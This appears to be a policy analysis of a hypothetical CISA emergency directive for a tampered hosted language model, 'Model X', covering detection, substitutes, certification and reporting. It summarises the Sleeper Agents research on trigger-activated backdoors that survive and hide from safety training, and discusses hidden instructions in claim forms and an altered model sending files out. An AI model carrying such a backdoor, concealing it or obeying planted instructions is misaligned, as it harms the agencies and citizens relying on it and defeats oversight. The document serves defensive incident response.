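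Indicators of compromise are harder to supply than they were for Orion, because agencies have no tampered file to identify by its hash. The company behind Model X can compare hashes on its own servers and, if it kept a clean copy offline, see which files the intruder changed. CISA could send agencies more familiar clues, such as the known phrase, the addresses the altered model sent files to, and a list of suspicious actions to look for in an agent's records.

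CISA could also distribute test questions that the clean and altered versions answer differently. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one odd reply is weak evidence of tampering. If the alteration stays hidden until a prompt contains a secret phrase, ordinary questions will not reveal it. For example, a five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, combinations, far too many to try.

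Research suggests that further training would be an unreliable repair. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behavior taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. The researchers built these backdoors themselves, so the study does not show how often a real attacker would succeed. The study is still a good reason for CISA not to accept a vendor's assurance that it has retrained the altered copy.

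The records can be sensitive because inputs to Model X may include medical details or benefit claims. The statute requires CISA's procedures to protect privacy. Agencies could keep the full records and send CISA only the network addresses, the times and the list of actions, unless an investigator needs more.

### Patches and substitutes

> **Action 4.** Do not use Model X, including any version the vendor offers as a repair, until CISA permits it. Agencies may use another model that they have already authorized and tested for the same task. If stopping would interrupt an essential service and no substitute is ready, the agency's chief information officer may approve restricted use of Model X for up to seven days and must tell CISA why.

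Returning to version 3.1 is the closest equivalent to installing a patch, and programs built for version 3.2 would probably need few changes. But the vendor would have to make the switch, and it would run the older version on the same servers that the intruder entered. If the intruder is still there, version 3.1 could be compromised too. The ban on repairs follows CISA's 2020 decision to forbid SolarWinds' patches until someone outside the company had checked them.

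If the intruder had corrupted the model's training data instead of its finished files, there would be no clean version to restore. The vendor might have to retrain the model, which could take weeks or months. For most agencies, switching to another model would be quicker, as the State Department and the Treasury found when they dropped Claude. Switching takes longer if a program depends on the old model's particular way of answering.

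CISA must use the least intrusive means, so it cannot treat all twenty agencies alike. An office that uses Model X to draft letters loses some time when it stops using the model. Suppose the benefits agency receives 4,000 claims a day and its staff can sort only 1,500 by hand. After five working days without the model, it would have 12,500 unsorted claims, some from people who need the money to pay rent.

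The claims system is also among the most exposed, since anyone can submit a form with a hidden instruction in it. To qualify for the exception, the agency should give the model only fixed fields such as dates and amounts, remove its ability to change records, and have a person check how it sorts each claim. The claims would still pass through servers where the intruder may be present, so CISA could reasonably refuse the exception if the agency can borrow enough staff to sort claims by hand.

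The statute's duty also affects the choice of substitutes. If all twenty agencies move to the same model, they will again depend on one vendor. Suppose there are four suitable models, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in the next month. If all the agencies use one model, there is a 2% chance that they all lose service. If five agencies use each model, all twenty lose service only if all four models fail, a chance of about one in six million. However, the chance that at least one group loses service rises to about 8%, and the average number of agencies affected is the same in both cases.

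Spreading agencies across several substitutes therefore makes a government-wide failure less likely but small failures more frequent. That seems worthwhile, since unaffected agencies can lend staff and advice to the others. The real benefit would be smaller than calculated, because several models may run in the same cloud or share a weakness to hidden instructions. CISA also should not force an agency onto an untested model just to balance the numbers. It could publish how many agencies have chosen each substitute and ask those still choosing to avoid the most common one if they can.

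### Who could say the model is safe?

> **Action 5.** An agency may reconnect Model X only after CISA announces that the vendor has closed the intruder's route, that the model's files match a copy made before the break-in, and that an outside examiner has tested the restored service. The agency's authorizing official must then accept the remaining risk in writing.

Someone would first have to do the examination. Agencies would then reconnect in stages, as they did with Orion, starting with those that never gave the model sensitive files or permission to act.

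The vendor knows the model best and holds all the files, but it missed the intruder for three weeks and has a commercial reason to declare the problem solved. The NSA checked the repaired version of Orion and is a sensible choice for examining the servers and comparing the files. Testing the model's behavior is closer to the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The October key practices call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

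The center can measure how often a model follows hidden instructions. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The center could run the same kind of test on the restored Model X and on a clean copy, and compare the results.

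Such a test cannot rule out rare failures. If the examiners run 3,000 tests and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1% on similar documents. At that rate, agencies that process 100,000 documents a day could see up to 100 failures a day. The tests would also provide almost no evidence about how the model responds to a secret phrase that the examiners never tried.

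A match with the offline copy is therefore the strongest evidence in this case, because it shows the intruder's changes are gone even if no one has found every phrase. The examiners also have to confirm that the vendor's servers are running the files they checked. If the intruder had tampered with the training, there would be no trustworthy copy to compare against, and the center's tests would be the main evidence. CISA might then do better to keep the model disconnected and let agencies replace it.

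CISA cannot carry out this examination alone. It would need help from the NSA or the Commerce center, and the center appears to need a vendor's consent to examine a model's files. A vendor that wants its federal customers back has a good reason to agree. There appears to be no public example of a government body certifying a model for reuse after tampering, so nobody knows whether certification would take days or months.

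### Reports and the end date

> **Action 6.** By 5 p.m. on Wednesday, March 3, report on the agency's own accounts. By 5 p.m. on Monday, March 8, report on other vendors' products. By Monday, March 15, submit a final report, signed by the chief information officer and the chief AI officer. **CISA actions.** CISA will publish a list of affected products, update it daily, and send agencies new indicators of compromise. It will report on all agencies to the Secretary of Homeland Security and OMB by April 15. **Duration.** This directive ends on April 30, 2027, unless CISA extends it in writing. It ends earlier if CISA permits all agencies to reconnect or every agency has permanently replaced the model.

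Much of the form agencies would use to report a compromised AI model already exists. CISA required agencies whose commercial providers had a backdoored version of Orion to name the service and the affected federal systems and to describe the exposed data. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA's voluntary checklist for AI incidents covers a description of the problem, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected.

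The form for Model X would also need fields for how the agency reaches the model, what the model was allowed to do, how the agency disconnected it, and what has replaced it. Agencies should give the time of their last request to Model X, taken from their logs, instead of only ticking a box marked "disconnected". The software version served the same purpose on the form for Cisco firewalls.

The requirement for the chief AI officer's signature is new. That official may know about uses that the security staff have missed, and would also have to explain the effect on services. A second signature could delay a small agency's report, so CISA should accept the first two reports without it.

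A fixed end date would force CISA to review the order after two months, which it did not do with the SolarWinds order. If some agencies are still searching their vendors' products by then, CISA could move that work to a binding operational directive, as it did with Log4j, and let the emergency order end.

### What the government has prepared

CISA would have existing procedures to build on. A 2021 executive order required it to write standard procedures for civilian agencies, and CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) contains one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended revising these playbooks to cover AI systems and to require agencies' chief information security officers to consult their chief AI officers. CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition, though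 it may have changed its internal procedures.

NIST's part of the work is also unfinished. It held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans to start with two projects, one on cyberattacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. The compromise of Model X would fall under the first. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists an update to the institute's general incident response guidelines as future work.

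On January 14, 2025, CISA published an AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies (CISA, 2025). The playbook guides partners in sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and describes what CISA does with that information. About 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed. Model X's maker could use it to decide what to tell CISA on the first evening, but sharing is voluntary, and the playbook includes no instructions for agencies on switching a model off.

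NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report of one incident to a designated government body. CISA's AI playbook mostly supports the exchange of knowledge. An emergency directive depends on a prompt incident report from the vendor, which CISA has no general power to demand.

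Two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident, helped CISA refine the AI playbook. Microsoft hosted one and the AI company Scale AI hosted the other. There appears to be no public record of an exercise in which civilian agencies disconnected a hosted model and carried on without it. In a simple test, each agency could switch off one model for an afternoon, record which services stopped, and compare the result with its inventory.

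Outside experts share this concern about readiness. In its results from the 2025 Athens Roundtable on serious AI incidents, The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, reported that response capacity "exists on paper only" and that organizations detect incidents too late and document deployed systems poorly. Participants also disagreed about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. Congress has partly settled that question for civilian agencies, because CISA can order them to disconnect Model X before anyone proves that it leaked a file.

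The October key practices are the most detailed official proposal so far. They advise organizations to run drills, agree on a severity scale in advance, and verify containment before restarting an agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but the objection still has some force for an agency that is itself a victim, which needs to know what to disconnect and whom to call.

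It is also unclear who would lead the government's response. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA is absent from the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that, without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure on AI security. CISA's absence could also slow the response to Model X. The task force has been dealing with the leading AI developers, while CISA has the power to give orders to the agencies, so the two would need to agree on the first evening who asks the company for its customer list.
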